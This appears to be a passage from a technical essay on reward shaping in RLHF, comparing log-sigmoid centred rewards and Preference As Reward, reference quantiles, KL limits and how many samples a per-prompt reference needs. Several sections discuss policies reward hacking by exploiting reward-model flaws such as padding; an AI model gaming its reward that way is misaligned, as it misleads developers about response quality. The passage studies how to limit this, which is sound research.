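Without a reference, the curve's slope at the worst response to B is 0.12, about the same as at a very good response to A. The reward gap between responses 8 and 1 is 1.21 on A and 0.12 on B. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 11 on A and by only 1.3 on B. With the reference, the factor is 75 on both prompts.

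The offset can also be too low. If C(x) shifted all of a prompt's scores to around −10, every slope would be close to 1, and training would amount to using the raw reward, with no protection against inflated scores. So the offset would determine which prompts barely train and which train without that protection.

With the reference in place, the curve limits how much reward the policy can gain by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Suppose response 8 scores 2.2 because of padding, and more padding would raise its score to 6. The raw reward would rise by 3.8 points, but the LSC reward would rise by only 0.38, and no score could raise it by more than 0.39.

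On prompt B without a reference, the transformed rewards differ very little. GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation, which brings the update back to its usual size. The worst response gets an advantage of −2.23 and the best one 1.03, compared with −1.55 and 1.76 for raw scores. The model therefore keeps training on this prompt, but the worst response contributes much more of the update. The division also counteracts a well-placed reference, because the group still produces a full-sized update even if every response is far above the reference.

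*SHIFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning video generators, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the spread. Its reward models are two-way classifiers with unbounded scores. Passing these scores through an uncentred sigmoid left the advantages close to zero and stalled training, so the method went back to raw scores and clipped the advantages instead. The scores were too far from the centre of the curve. This can happen even when zero has a defined meaning, as it does for a classifier, so an arbitrary offset was probably not the cause.

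### Testing the two parts separately

Wang and colleagues tested centring and the log-sigmoid on helpfulness, separately and together. Centring alone performed the same as the raw reward, as expected from the algebra. The log-sigmoid alone performed worse, and only the combination improved on the raw reward.

Like centring, the contrastive rewards of Shen and colleagues subtract a per-prompt number. Wang and colleagues, who also trained with PPO and swept the KL coefficient for each reward, found no gain from centring. The models and data were different, but this result makes it more likely that the gains from contrastive rewards came from the changes of scale that accompanied the subtraction.

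The log-sigmoid result is harder to interpret because the experiment tested only one constant, zero. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why zero might fail: the offset differs between prompts, so no constant suits all of them, and zero may be too high or too low on most prompts. A run with a single well-chosen constant, such as the 85th percentile of scores across all prompts, would distinguish between these explanations.

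Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Sigmoid-like curves gave higher win rates when applied to centred scores than to raw ones, and a sigmoid with no reference did much worse than one with a single reference response per prompt. These experiments didn't include a tuned constant either. There is therefore good evidence that a curve needs a sensible centre, but the case for a different centre on each prompt depends more on the argument about offsets and on the large differences between prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured in raw scores.

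### References as weights between goals

The reference is also useful when training combines several reward models. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the two LSC rewards.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The raw leads add up to 4.39 points for each response, so the sum of raw rewards doesn't favour either. With β = 1, the sum of LSC rewards favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8.

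Raw rewards usually need weights to set the balance between goals. With LSC, the references set that balance instead. If we lower the reference for helpfulness, that reward saturates sooner, and training concentrates on harmlessness. The independence assumption could fail if, for example, annotators who dislike a preachy tone mark a response down on both qualities.

### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues propose a different curve, Preference As Reward (PAR), which leaves out the logarithm and averages over M reference responses:

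r_PAR(x,y) = (1/M) · Σ_m σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref,m)).

The references come from the starting policy, ten per prompt by default. A response's reward is its average predicted preference over these references, the compromise between raw scores and ranks described earlier. If the eight scores on prompt A serve as references, response 1 gets 0.22 and response 8 gets 0.81.

LSC and PAR define a good response in the same way, but LSC uses the logarithm of the probability P that a response is good, while PAR uses P itself. Maximising PAR's average reward means maximising the reward model's predicted win rate against the starting policy. The optimal policies are π0·P^(1/β) for LSC with a single reference and π0·exp(P/β) for PAR.

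The first of PAR's two design principles is that the reward should be bounded. Fu and colleagues suspect that very large rewards make it harder for PPO's critic to predict the return (the sum of the rewards still to come in a response), which would make advantages unstable and updates too aggressive. In their experiments, capping the raw reward raised the win rate, and so did increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. But a larger coefficient doesn't bound the reward, so the second result supports limiting the policy's movement more than bounding the reward.

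The second principle is that the reward should grow quickly at first and then level off gradually. The idea is that improving low-scoring responses is relatively safe, while pushing high scores higher risks reward hacking. Centred scores start around zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Fu and colleagues also tried a curve that starts slowly and levels off abruptly, σ(3(r − r_ref − 3)). Training with it gave lower win rates at first and led to reward hacking later.

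That curve is a sigmoid three times as steep as PAR's, with its centre 3 points above the reference score. Its slope at the reference is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR. The two curves differ in both centre and steepness, and the slow start could come entirely from a centre that was too high.

### Two theorems about variance

Fu and colleagues support PAR with two theorems about noise in training. In one, they show that if the reward at every token is between −1 and 1, and each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The theorem requires a discount γ below 1, but the PPO experiments used γ = 1, where the bound is infinite. Even γ = 0.99 would give a bound of 10,000, which is too loose to be useful.

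The conclusion still follows from a simpler argument. PAR gives its reward only at the last token, so apart from the KL terms, the undiscounted return is a single number between 0 and 1, and its variance can't exceed 0.25. The same limit holds for any curve that runs from 0 to 1, so the argument supports bounding the reward but not using the sigmoid in particular.

The other theorem concerns the policy gradient. A judge could compare a response with the reference and vote 1 with probability σ(r − r_ref) and 0 otherwise. We could then multiply the response's gradient by the vote, by σ(r − r_ref) itself, or by any other quantity with the same average for that response. Of these, σ(r − r_ref) gives the lowest variance. The proof splits the variance into a part due to which response the policy samples and a part due to the vote. Replacing the vote with its average removes the second part.

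This is correct, but it compares the sigmoid only with noisier estimates that have the same average. It doesn't cover the raw reward, LSC or tanh, which have different averages, or subtracting a baseline, which can reduce variance further. The same proof would show that log σ(r − r_ref) has the lowest variance among all estimates with its average. The theorem is a good reason to use the reward model's predicted preference instead of simulating votes, but not a reason to prefer the sigmoid to another curve.

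### Very weak responses

The slope of PAR with one reference is σ(r − r_ref)·σ(r_ref − r), which is the LSC slope times the chance of beating the reference. The two slopes are therefore nearly equal well above the reference and very different well below it.

| Score minus reference | LSC reward | PAR reward | LSC slope | PAR slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
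| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When a response scores five points below the reference, raising its score by one point adds 0.99 to the LSC reward but only 0.01 to the PAR reward. Small improvements to a terrible response therefore still earn a substantial increase in reward under LSC, but almost none under PAR.

This matters less if the policy also produces ordinary responses to the same prompt. Moving from five points below the reference to the reference itself still raises the PAR reward by 0.49, so training shifts probability towards the ordinary responses. Because PAR's references come from the starting policy, the policy should produce such responses to most prompts at the start of training. If the references came from a different source, such as a much stronger model, every response the policy can produce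 might be five points below the reference. PAR would then provide almost no signal and could fail to train the policy at all. LSC would still train it, but would act much like the raw reward and lose its protection against inflated scores.

PAR has an advantage over LSC when a response is very bad. A garbled response 20 points below the reference gets an LSC reward of about −20, and an error of that size would add 400 to a critic's squared loss. With PAR, the same response gets a reward close to 0, and no error in predicting the final reward needs to exceed 1. LSC meets only half of the first design principle because it is bounded above but not below. This may explain why PAR held its win rate for longer in Fu and colleagues' runs, but other things also differed, including the position of the centre.

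### What a bound does to the optimum

Bounding the reward also limits how far the optimal policy can move. If rewards are between 0 and B, the optimal policy multiplies any response's probability by at most e^(B/β), so the KL divergence can't exceed B/β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of this order and uses it to justify bounded rewards.

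For PAR, B is 1, so the limit is 1/β. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, which allows a divergence of up to 200. But in Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' harmlessness runs, a policy trained on the raw reward was already giving similar answers to different questions at a divergence of about 14. The small coefficient also offsets much of the saturation. In the example with chances of 99% and 99.9%, PAR multiplies the better response's relative probability by 1.01 at β = 1 but by 6 at β = 0.005.

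LSC also limits the divergence, even though its reward has no lower bound. Its reward never exceeds 0, and with the reference at the 85th percentile, 15% of the starting policy's responses get a reward of at least log 0.5. The KL divergence at the optimum is therefore at most 1.9 + 0.69/β, which is about 7 at the largest β in the helpfulness runs and 36 at the smallest. Very low rewards don't loosen this limit, because they only remove probability from responses that are already bad.

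Wang, Lin and colleagues also find that a step function, 0 below a threshold m(x) and B above it, leads to the highest average score of any reward between 0 and B once the policy has reached its optimum. The best threshold for a prompt equals the average score of the policy that the threshold produces. In practice they soften the step to B·σ(α(r(x,y) − m(x))), where α sets the steepness. This function has the same shape as PAR with one reference.

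Their theorem treats the reward model's score as the user's true preference, and only the bound protects against errors. It therefore identifies the curve that maximises the score for a given bound, which could be a poor choice if high scores are unreliable. But it gives a separate reason for a per-prompt centre. If the starting policy gives the eight responses equally often, B = 1 and β = 0.5, the best threshold is 1.33 for prompt A and 4.33 for prompt B. Responses 7 and 8 then get the full reward on both prompts. With β = 0.2, the thresholds rise to 2.11 and 5.11, and only response 8 is above them.

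## How high should the reference quantile be?

The published default for the LSC transformation is the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores. A lower reference puts more weight on weak responses but flattens the reward once a response reaches a modest score. A higher reference keeps rewarding improvement at higher scores, where the reward model is less reliable, and an extremely high one turns LSC back into the raw reward. No published experiment appears to have varied the quantile for LSC while holding everything else fixed, so the case for any value rests on the shape of the curve and some indirect comparisons.

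### What a higher reference changes

A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of prompt A's eight scores has 50th, 75th, 85th and 95th percentiles of about 0.50, 1.15, 1.50 and 2.09. The table shows the slope of the LSC reward at the lowest score in the group, at the highest, and at 5.0, a score the policy might reach later in training. The last column shows how much the reward can still rise once a response scores 2.2.

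| Reference | Slope at −1.0 | Slope at 2.2 | Slope at 5.0 | Reward left above 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile (0.50) | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.17 |
| 75th percentile (1.15) | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.021 | 0.30 |
| 85th percentile (1.50) | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| 95th percentile (2.09) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.052 | 0.64 |
| Raw reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |

Every slope rises with the reference, but the slopes at high scores rise much faster. An extra point is worth 5.3 times as much to response 1 as to response 8 when the reference is the median, but only twice as much when it is the 95th percentile.

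This ratio has a limit in each direction. When both scores are far above the reference, each extra point divides the slope by e (about 2.7), so a gap of 3.2 points gives a ratio of about 25. When both are far below it, the slopes are almost 1, so the ratio is also almost 1. LSC is then the raw reward minus a constant, so it has the same optimum and leads to the same over-optimisation.

Wang and colleagues describe the same two failures. If the reference is too low, the reward saturates while the responses still need improvement, and if it is too high, the curve has no effect.

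### Why β has to move with the reference

A higher reference makes every slope steeper, so the policy moves further from its starting point at the same β. Suppose the starting policy gives the eight responses to prompt A equally often. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by σ(r − r_ref)^(1/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table gives this policy's KL divergence from the starting policy at β = 0.5, and the β at which each reward would give a divergence of 0.56.

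| Reward | KL at β = 0.5 | β for a KL of 0.56 | Response 8 over response 1 | Score of 5.0 over response 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSC, 50th percentile | 0.29 | 0.31 | × 145 | × 1.7 |
| LSC, 75th percentile | 0.46 | 0.43 | × 94 | × 1.9 |
| LSC, 85th percentile | 0.56 | 0.50 | × 78 | × 2.1 |
| LSC, 95th percentile | 0.72 | 0.61 | × 61 | × 2.6 |
| Raw reward | 1.15 | 0.86 | × 41 | × 26 |

If a developer raised the reference from the median to the 95th percentile without changing β, the divergence would grow 2.5 times. Any difference in the results could then come from the larger divergence instead of the new curve.

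The last two columns show how much the optimal policy raises one response's probability relative to another's, with divergence held equal across the rewards. The last column assumes that the starting policy also gives, very rarely, a response that scores 5.0 because of a flaw in the reward model. The raw reward multiplies the ratio of this response's probability to response 8's by 26, while LSC multiplies it by between 1.7 and 2.6, depending on the quantile.

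On this prompt, using a curve at all matters far more than where its centre lies between the median and the 95th percentile. The trade-off between quantiles is modest. However, the calculation describes the optimum, and the choice could affect a policy more strongly partway through training.

Wang and colleagues retuned β when they switched from the raw reward to LSC. For harmlessness, β ranged from about 0.20 to 0.47 with the raw reward and from 0.03 to 0.29 with LSC. They chose these values to produce policies at comparable distances from the starting policy. A fair test of several quantiles would need a similar sweep of β for each.

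### The same quantile can give different curves

The reference quantile determines where the curve bends, but not how much of the bend a prompt's scores cover. For every prompt, the LSC slope falls mostly within two reward points of the reference. We can see the effect by shrinking or stretching the distances between prompt A's scores while keeping their pattern the same and the reference at the 85th percentile.

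| Gap between lowest and highest score | Slope at lowest | Slope at highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| 3.2 (prompt A) | 0.92 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

With a gap of 0.2, LSC is almost a straight line with a slope of about 0.5, which amounts to using the raw reward with β doubled. Moving the reference from the median to the 95th percentile changes the slopes by only about 0.025. With a gap of 10, LSC rises almost one-for-one with the raw reward through most of the range and then nearly flattens.

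This is reasonable if the reward model's scale is right, because people hardly care which response they get when the scores differ by 0.2. If the scale is unreliable, changing the quantile alone can't correct it. A developer would also need to adjust the curve's steepness, for example by tuning α in log σ(α(r − r_ref)).

The shape of the score distribution can matter even more than its width. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's responses to a hard question are good, and that these all score 4 points above the rest. If the reference is the 85th percentile, it falls among the bad responses, so the reward curve flattens just where responses start to be good. A good response then gets only 0.68 more reward than a bad one, and at β = 0.5 the optimal policy gives good responses 17% of the time. If the reference is the 97th percentile, it falls among the good responses. The difference in reward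 is then 3.3, and the share of good responses rises to 98%.

On an easier question where 60% of responses are good, both percentiles would fall among the good ones, so the choice between them would make no difference. A quantile therefore defines "good enough" relative to what the starting policy usually produces, and if those responses are all poor, the one at the 85th percentile is poor too.

### The published choices

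Wang and colleagues say the reference should represent a good response that the model can reach, with a reward in the range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. They report that the 85th percentile works well as a default for helpfulness, but they don't show results for other values.

Reaching the reference matters less for LSC than for PAR, because LSC still rewards improvement far below it. The requirement about the reward model is a reason not to go much higher than the 85th percentile. In the runs by Fu and colleagues, the judged win rate started to fall about 1.4 points above the references, which were ordinary responses from the starting policy. On prompt A, the 85th percentile is 1.0 point above the mean and the 95th is 1.6 points above it. If the same limit applied there, the 95th percentile would lie where higher scores no longer meant better responses. The limit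 came from an average over many prompts, and it could easily differ for another reward model.

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used canned refusals as the reference instead of a quantile. Refusing is nearly always harmless enough, so this reference sets a similar standard on every prompt. If the starting policy's responses are already much safer than the refusal, the reward is flat and training changes them little. If they are all dangerous, the reward keeps rising until they are about as safe as a refusal. An 85th-percentile reference would itself be dangerous in that case, because it would be one of those responses.

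Wang and colleagues did vary the quantile that defines a win in their evaluation. They scored responses with a larger reward model that they hadn't used in training, and counted a response as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. They chose these thresholds to make winning hard enough to separate the methods, and report consistent results at other thresholds. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on one definition of a win, but these results don't show whether a policy trained with a different reference quantile would do better.

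Fu and colleagues also tested LSC only at the 85th percentile. PAR is centred near the middle of the score distribution, but its curve has a different shape, so we can't tell which centre is better by comparing the two. Fu and colleagues list how quickly a shaped reward should rise and level off as an open question.

### Lower references for two goals

When training combines helpfulness and harmlessness, the sum of the two LSC rewards favours balanced responses, as the earlier example with a ratio of 1.8 showed, because the weaker attribute has the steeper slope. A response with a 45% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness has slopes of 0.55 and 0.01, so an extra point of helpfulness is worth 55 times as much as an extra point of harmlessness. With raw rewards and equal weights, the two points would be worth the same.

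In the example, the assumption that people judge the two qualities independently barely matters. The balanced response has a 90% chance of passing on each quality, so its chance of passing both must be between 80% and 90%, however the judgements are related. For the response with chances of 45% and 99%, it must be between 44% and 45%. The balanced response is therefore 1.8 to 2.0 times as likely to pass both. The assumption matters much more when both chances are near 50%, which is where a typical response starts with median references. The chance of passing both could then be anything from 0% to 50%.

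The references for two goals were lower than for one:

| Training goal | Method | Helpfulness reference | Harmlessness reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | PPO | 85th percentile | None |
| Harmlessness | PPO | None | Canned refusals |
| Both | Best-of-k | Median | Median |
| Both | PPO | 75th percentile | Median |

Best-of-k is best-of-N sampling with the combined reward. For the two-goal PPO runs, the paper states only the change to helpfulness, so the median for harmlessness in the last row is an inference.

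Wang and colleagues argue that a lower reference quantile is safe when there are two goals, because meeting both is harder, which keeps the reward from saturating too early. A rough calculation supports this. If the two scores were independent, a response from the starting policy would beat both medians 25% of the time and both 85th percentiles about 2% of the time. The starting policy's scores tend to move in opposite directions, so beating both is even rarer.

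They raised the helpfulness reference for PPO because the weighted sum of raw rewards had worked best with a helpfulness weight of 0.6 in PPO and 0.5 in best-of-k. The new reference has a similar effect at the start of training. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1, the slope for a typical response is 0.66 with the 75th percentile as the reference and 0.50 with the median. Helpfulness therefore gets 57% of the total slope. Unlike a fixed weight, this share changes as the response improves on either quality.

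Wang and colleagues say these settings are probably not optimal. They chose the settings by matching the best weights for the raw rewards rather than by comparing references.

In the main test, a response won if the larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both qualities. The sum of LSC rewards did better than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, both in best-of-k (k up to 191) and in PPO. It did better even when the policy stayed close to its starting point. Reward hacking is limited there, so much of that gain probably came from favouring balanced responses. As PPO moved the policy further away, the weighted sum got worse and the gap became much larger.

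The weighted sum also led to worse reward hacking than training on a single reward did. It pushed the policy toward very high harmlessness scores, and the policy could then keep its helpfulness score up only by exploiting the helpfulness model more heavily.

The definition of a win favours LSC because it requires success on both qualities and uses the same medians as the best-of-k references. The test is fair if the developer wants responses to meet both standards, but it is less informative if a large gain in helpfulness could justify a small loss in harmlessness.

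### A threshold equal to the policy's own average

A developer could use the threshold from the step-function reward of Wang, Lin and colleagues instead of choosing a quantile from experience. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a designer first commits to a shaped reward between 0 and B, and the language model responds with the optimal policy under the KL penalty. The designer wants that policy to have the highest possible average score r(x,y).

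The solution follows from one derivative. If π is the optimal policy, raising the shaped reward of response y by a small amount changes the average score at the rate

π(y|x) · (r(x,y) − E_π[r]) / β.

This is positive when y scores above the policy's average and negative when it scores below. The best reward is therefore B above the average and 0 below it, so the threshold m(x) is the policy's average.

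Finding the threshold requires only samples from the starting policy. For any trial threshold m, each response with reward r at or above m gets a weight of e^(B/β), and the others get a weight of 1. The weighted average of r − m falls steadily as m rises, so a simple search finds the one value of m where the average is zero. For prompt A with B/β = 2, the search gives the earlier value of 1.33.

For a normal distribution of scores, the solution corresponds to a percentile that depends only on B/β:

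| B/β | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 61st percentile |
| 1 | 65th percentile |
| 2 | 78th percentile |
| 3 | 88th percentile |
| 5 | 97th percentile |

According to this analysis, the best threshold depends on how far the reward can push the policy from its starting point. At a B/β of about 2.7, the best threshold would be the 85th percentile. It should be higher when the reward can push the policy further, because the policy can then produce high-scoring responses often enough to meet a stricter threshold.

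These percentiles don't carry over directly to LSC. A step function gives every response below the threshold the same reward, so on prompt A, scores of 0.9 and −1.0 are rewarded equally. A high threshold therefore removes most of the distinctions between responses. LSC keeps them because its slope is close to 1 well below the reference.

The theorem also fixes B and β rather than the KL divergence. At a given divergence, no reward shaping can produce a higher average score than the raw reward, because the raw reward's optimal policy by definition has the highest average score at that divergence. On prompt A, the step function with B/β = 2 reaches an average score of 1.33 at a divergence of 0.47, while LSC with the 75th percentile and β = 0.5 reaches 1.41 at 0.46.

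The paper's motivating example has the same limitation. A starting policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 1, training on these values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to 23%. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, but lowering β from 1 to 1/3 with the original rewards would have exactly the same effect. Either way, the KL divergence increases from about 0.07 to 1.0.

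The experiments steer a fixed model as it generates text instead of training it. They use ARGS, which scores possible next tokens with the reward model, and controlled decoding, which trains a separate network to predict the final score. The closest published evidence on where to put the centre is an experiment that uses the sigmoid version of the reward to compare the derived threshold with the mean score of ten samples. The prompts came from a collection of Reddit questions and the responses from Qwen3-8B.

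| Reward | Average score, ARGS | Average score, controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Sigmoid centred on the mean | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred on the derived threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The derived threshold did better with both methods, but the actual centres were probably not far apart. For numerical stability, Wang, Lin and colleagues capped the weight e^(B/β) at 2. For normally distributed scores, this keeps the threshold at or below the 61st percentile, even when B/β is 5 and the theoretical value is the 97th. The percentile applies most directly to controlled decoding, because ARGS computes its threshold from the scores of next tokens rather than those of whole responses.

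The comparison therefore supports a centre somewhat above the mean, but not a very high one. Both versions used the same B and steepness, so the mean-centred version was not tuned separately. The average score also came from the reward model that guided the decoding, so a higher average doesn't establish that the responses were better.

Two other findings concern prompts whose scores have different spreads. Making the sigmoid steeper kept improving the average score when B was small, but when B was large, the score rose and then fell as the curve became too steep. Wang, Lin and colleagues also reduced B on prompts where the sampled scores were close together, so that the sigmoid wouldn't magnify trivial differences. LSC doesn't need this adjustment because its slope never exceeds 1.

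### When only the best response counts

All these curves level off at high scores, which makes sense if every response has to be good enough. For a user who keeps only the best of several responses, the reward should have the opposite shape, as in InfAlign's transformation for best-of-N. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the optimal policy for max@k, the expected highest score among k responses. They show that ordinary training reaches the same policy if the transformed reward has slope

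k · F(r)^(k−1),

where F(r) is the share of the optimal policy's responses that score at most r. A higher score affects the maximum only if the other k − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability F(r)^(k−1), and each of the k responses could be the best one.

With k = 4, the slope is 0.5 at the median of that policy's scores, 2.5 at the 85th percentile and 3.4 at the 95th. Training would therefore concentrate on responses near the top, whereas LSC reduces the reward for further improvement there. A learned reward model's largest positive errors tend to be at the top, so this concentration could make over-optimisation worse. The experiments by Matrenok, Menet and colleagues cover mathematical reasoning and code generation, where a program can check the answers and this risk is much smaller.

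## How many samples does the reference need?

The number of samples depends on how training uses the reference. If training only subtracts the mean reward, one to five responses per prompt can be enough, and a single response was enough for PAR. Estimating a high quantile, such as the 85th percentile, takes dozens because few responses in a small sample score near it.

### Estimating the 85th percentile

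The empirical quantile comes straight from the sorted scores, with interpolation between neighbours. For the eight scores on prompt A, it gives an 85th percentile of 1.47. The normal estimate assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and calculates

mean + z × standard deviation,

where z is 1.04 for the 85th percentile. For prompt A, this gives 1.50.

The two numbers nearly agree here, but another set of eight responses to the same prompt could change both substantially. In large samples, the standard error of the empirical quantile is √(q(1 − q)/n)/f, where q is 0.85 and f is the density of scores at the quantile. Scores are sparse near a high quantile, so f is small and the error is large. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is (0.357/0.233)/√n, or 1.53/√n. The normal estimate has a standard error of √(1 + z²/2)/√n, or 1.24/√n. It is less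 noisy because every score contributes to the mean and the standard deviation.

| Estimate | Standard error × √n | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Median, empirical | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 85th percentile, empirical | 1.53 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 85th percentile, normal estimate | 1.24 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 95th percentile, empirical | 2.11 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 95th percentile, normal estimate | 1.53 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

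An error of 0.54 in either direction puts the estimated 85th percentile anywhere from the 69th to the 94th. With 64 samples, the range narrows to the 80th through the 89th. Small samples also make the interpolated value too low on average. With eight normal scores, it averages about 0.83, which is close to the 80th percentile, instead of 1.04.

These errors grow in proportion to the spread of a prompt's scores, while the LSC curve bends over the same few reward points on every prompt. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, keeping the standard error to 0.2 reward points takes 59 samples with the empirical quantile or 39 with the normal estimate. If the standard deviation is 3, it takes nine times as many samples with either method.

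A developer may not need that precision. If training only subtracts the reference, the error doesn't affect the optimum. On a prompt like A, even moving a curve's centre from the median to the 95th percentile had a modest effect at equal KL divergence.

### When the scores are not normal

More samples don't correct the error from assuming the wrong distribution shape. The table shows what the normal estimate would give with unlimited samples. The distribution with the long upper tail is exponential with a standard deviation of 1, and the one with the long lower tail is its mirror image. In the last three rows, every response scores either 0 or 4.

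| Scores | True 85th percentile | Normal estimate | Responses scoring below the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.04 | 1.04 | 85% |
| Long upper tail | 1.90 | 2.04 | 87% |
| Long lower tail | −0.16 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 5% score 4 | 0 | 1.10 | 95% |
| 20% score 4 | 4 | 2.46 | 80% |
| 60% score 4 | 4 | 4.43 | 100% |

A prompt's scores have a long lower tail when most responses are fine and a few are terrible. The terrible ones inflate the standard deviation, which pushes the normal estimate above the best score the starting policy can get. The empirical quantile is better for such a prompt at any sample size. Its standard error is only 0.42/√n because scores are dense near the top, while the normal estimate has a standard error of 1.04/√n and is also too high by 0.20.

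When the reward distribution has two peaks, the estimate can fall between them, where no response scores. This error isn't always harmful. In the earlier example with 5% good responses, the mistaken reference of 1.10 would raise the LSC optimum's share of good responses from 17% to 43%.

### Predicting the reference from the prompt

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the SFT model, scored them, and calculated the mean and standard deviation for each prompt. They then trained two models to predict these numbers from the prompt alone. The reference for any quantile is

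predicted mean + s × predicted standard deviation,

with s at about 0.7 for the 75th percentile and 1.04 for the 85th. One pair of models therefore covers every quantile, at the price of assuming normal scores on every prompt.

A predictor can average out sampling noise across similar prompts and supply a reference for a new prompt without sampling any responses. But it has to learn the reward model's arbitrary offsets. Suppose prompts' mean rewards vary as much as the rewards for responses to one prompt, which is within the range that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured. A predictor that explains 90% of the variation in the means would still have a typical error of about 0.32 standard deviations, the same as an average of ten responses. For prompts that already have 64 samples, using those samples directly would be more accurate. Wang and colleagues don't report their predictors' errors,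 so we can't tell how precise their references were.

When Fu and colleagues tested LSC, they skipped the predictor and applied the normal formula to each prompt's own reference scores. If they used their default of ten references, the standard error was about 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for 64 references.

### What the sample-count experiments found

Shen and colleagues computed contrastive rewards by subtracting the mean reward of k SFT responses, and they varied k. The first three results columns show the win rate minus the loss rate against PPO, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4 with human help. The last two show the win rate against PPO according to UltraRM, an outside reward model.

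| k | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Dialogue, UltraRM | Summaries, UltraRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 49.2% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 52.4% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 54.4% | 80.0% |

On a third dataset, about safety, UltraRM's figure barely moved (51.4%, 51.4% and 51.8%).

Shen and colleagues conclude that more samples help and that noise cancels most of the benefit of a single sample on helpfulness and summaries. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because, with about 100 prompts per task, each gap in the first three columns has a standard error of roughly 9 points. The gaps for summaries at k = 1 and k = 3 are also uncertain, because they match the printed win and loss rates only if those rates are swapped in the paper.

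The benefit of adding reference samples diminishes rapidly. If the policy is still close to the SFT model, subtracting the mean of k samples gives an average squared advantage of (1 + 1/k) times the variance of the scores. This factor is 2 for one sample, 1.33 for three and 1.2 for five, and it never falls below 1. On prompt A, a single-sample baseline is noisier than raw scores, with an average squared advantage of 1.87 compared with 1.18. On prompt B, which has an offset of 3, the same baseline reduces the average from 13.18 to 1.87. A single sample therefore helps when offsets are large compared with the spread of scores.

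Fu and colleagues ran a similar test for PAR, with 1 to 10 references per prompt. The reward and win-rate curves looked alike for every number of references, so a single reference was enough. Their test set had at most 256 prompts, so they could have missed differences of a few points.

### Why one random reference can be enough

If we sample one PAR reference from the starting policy, the expected value of σ(r − r_ref) is its average over all of that policy's responses. The policy gradient is proportional to the reward, so its expected value is the same with one reference as with a thousand. Using one reference makes each reward noisier, but the noise averages out over the tens of thousands of prompts in training.

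For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, using a single reference roughly doubles the variance of the PAR reward, and using a single sample similarly doubles the average squared advantage with contrastive rewards. It would be odd if this extra noise hurt only one method. Part of the difference may be chance, since the test sets are small. The sigmoid also limits the effect of an outlier reference. If the only reference is a garbled response that scores 20 points too low, the contrastive reward rises by 20, while the PAR reward can rise by at most 1.

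The same argument fails for a high quantile. With a single response, the estimated 85th percentile is that response's score. Its expected value is the mean, which for normal scores is about one standard deviation below the true 85th percentile. Using more prompts does not remove this bias. The normal estimate needs at least two responses per prompt to measure any spread, and several more to measure it well.

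### Small groups on hard and easy prompts

A group mean from eight responses is itself an estimate of the policy's average reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied its errors when a program marks answers as right or wrong. They looked only at mixed groups, which contain at least one right and one wrong answer, because other groups contribute no gradient. If p is the policy's true success rate, the average group mean in mixed groups of size G is

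(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G).

For groups of eight, this gives:

| True success rate | Share of groups that are mixed | Average baseline in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.149 |
| 12.5% | 66% | 0.190 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.500 |
| 87.5% | 66% | 0.810 |

In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, the baseline is on average too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. For example, a mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, even if the true success rate p is 5%. The average error never exceeds 1/G, where G is the group size, and it shrinks quickly as G grows unless p is close to 0 or 1.

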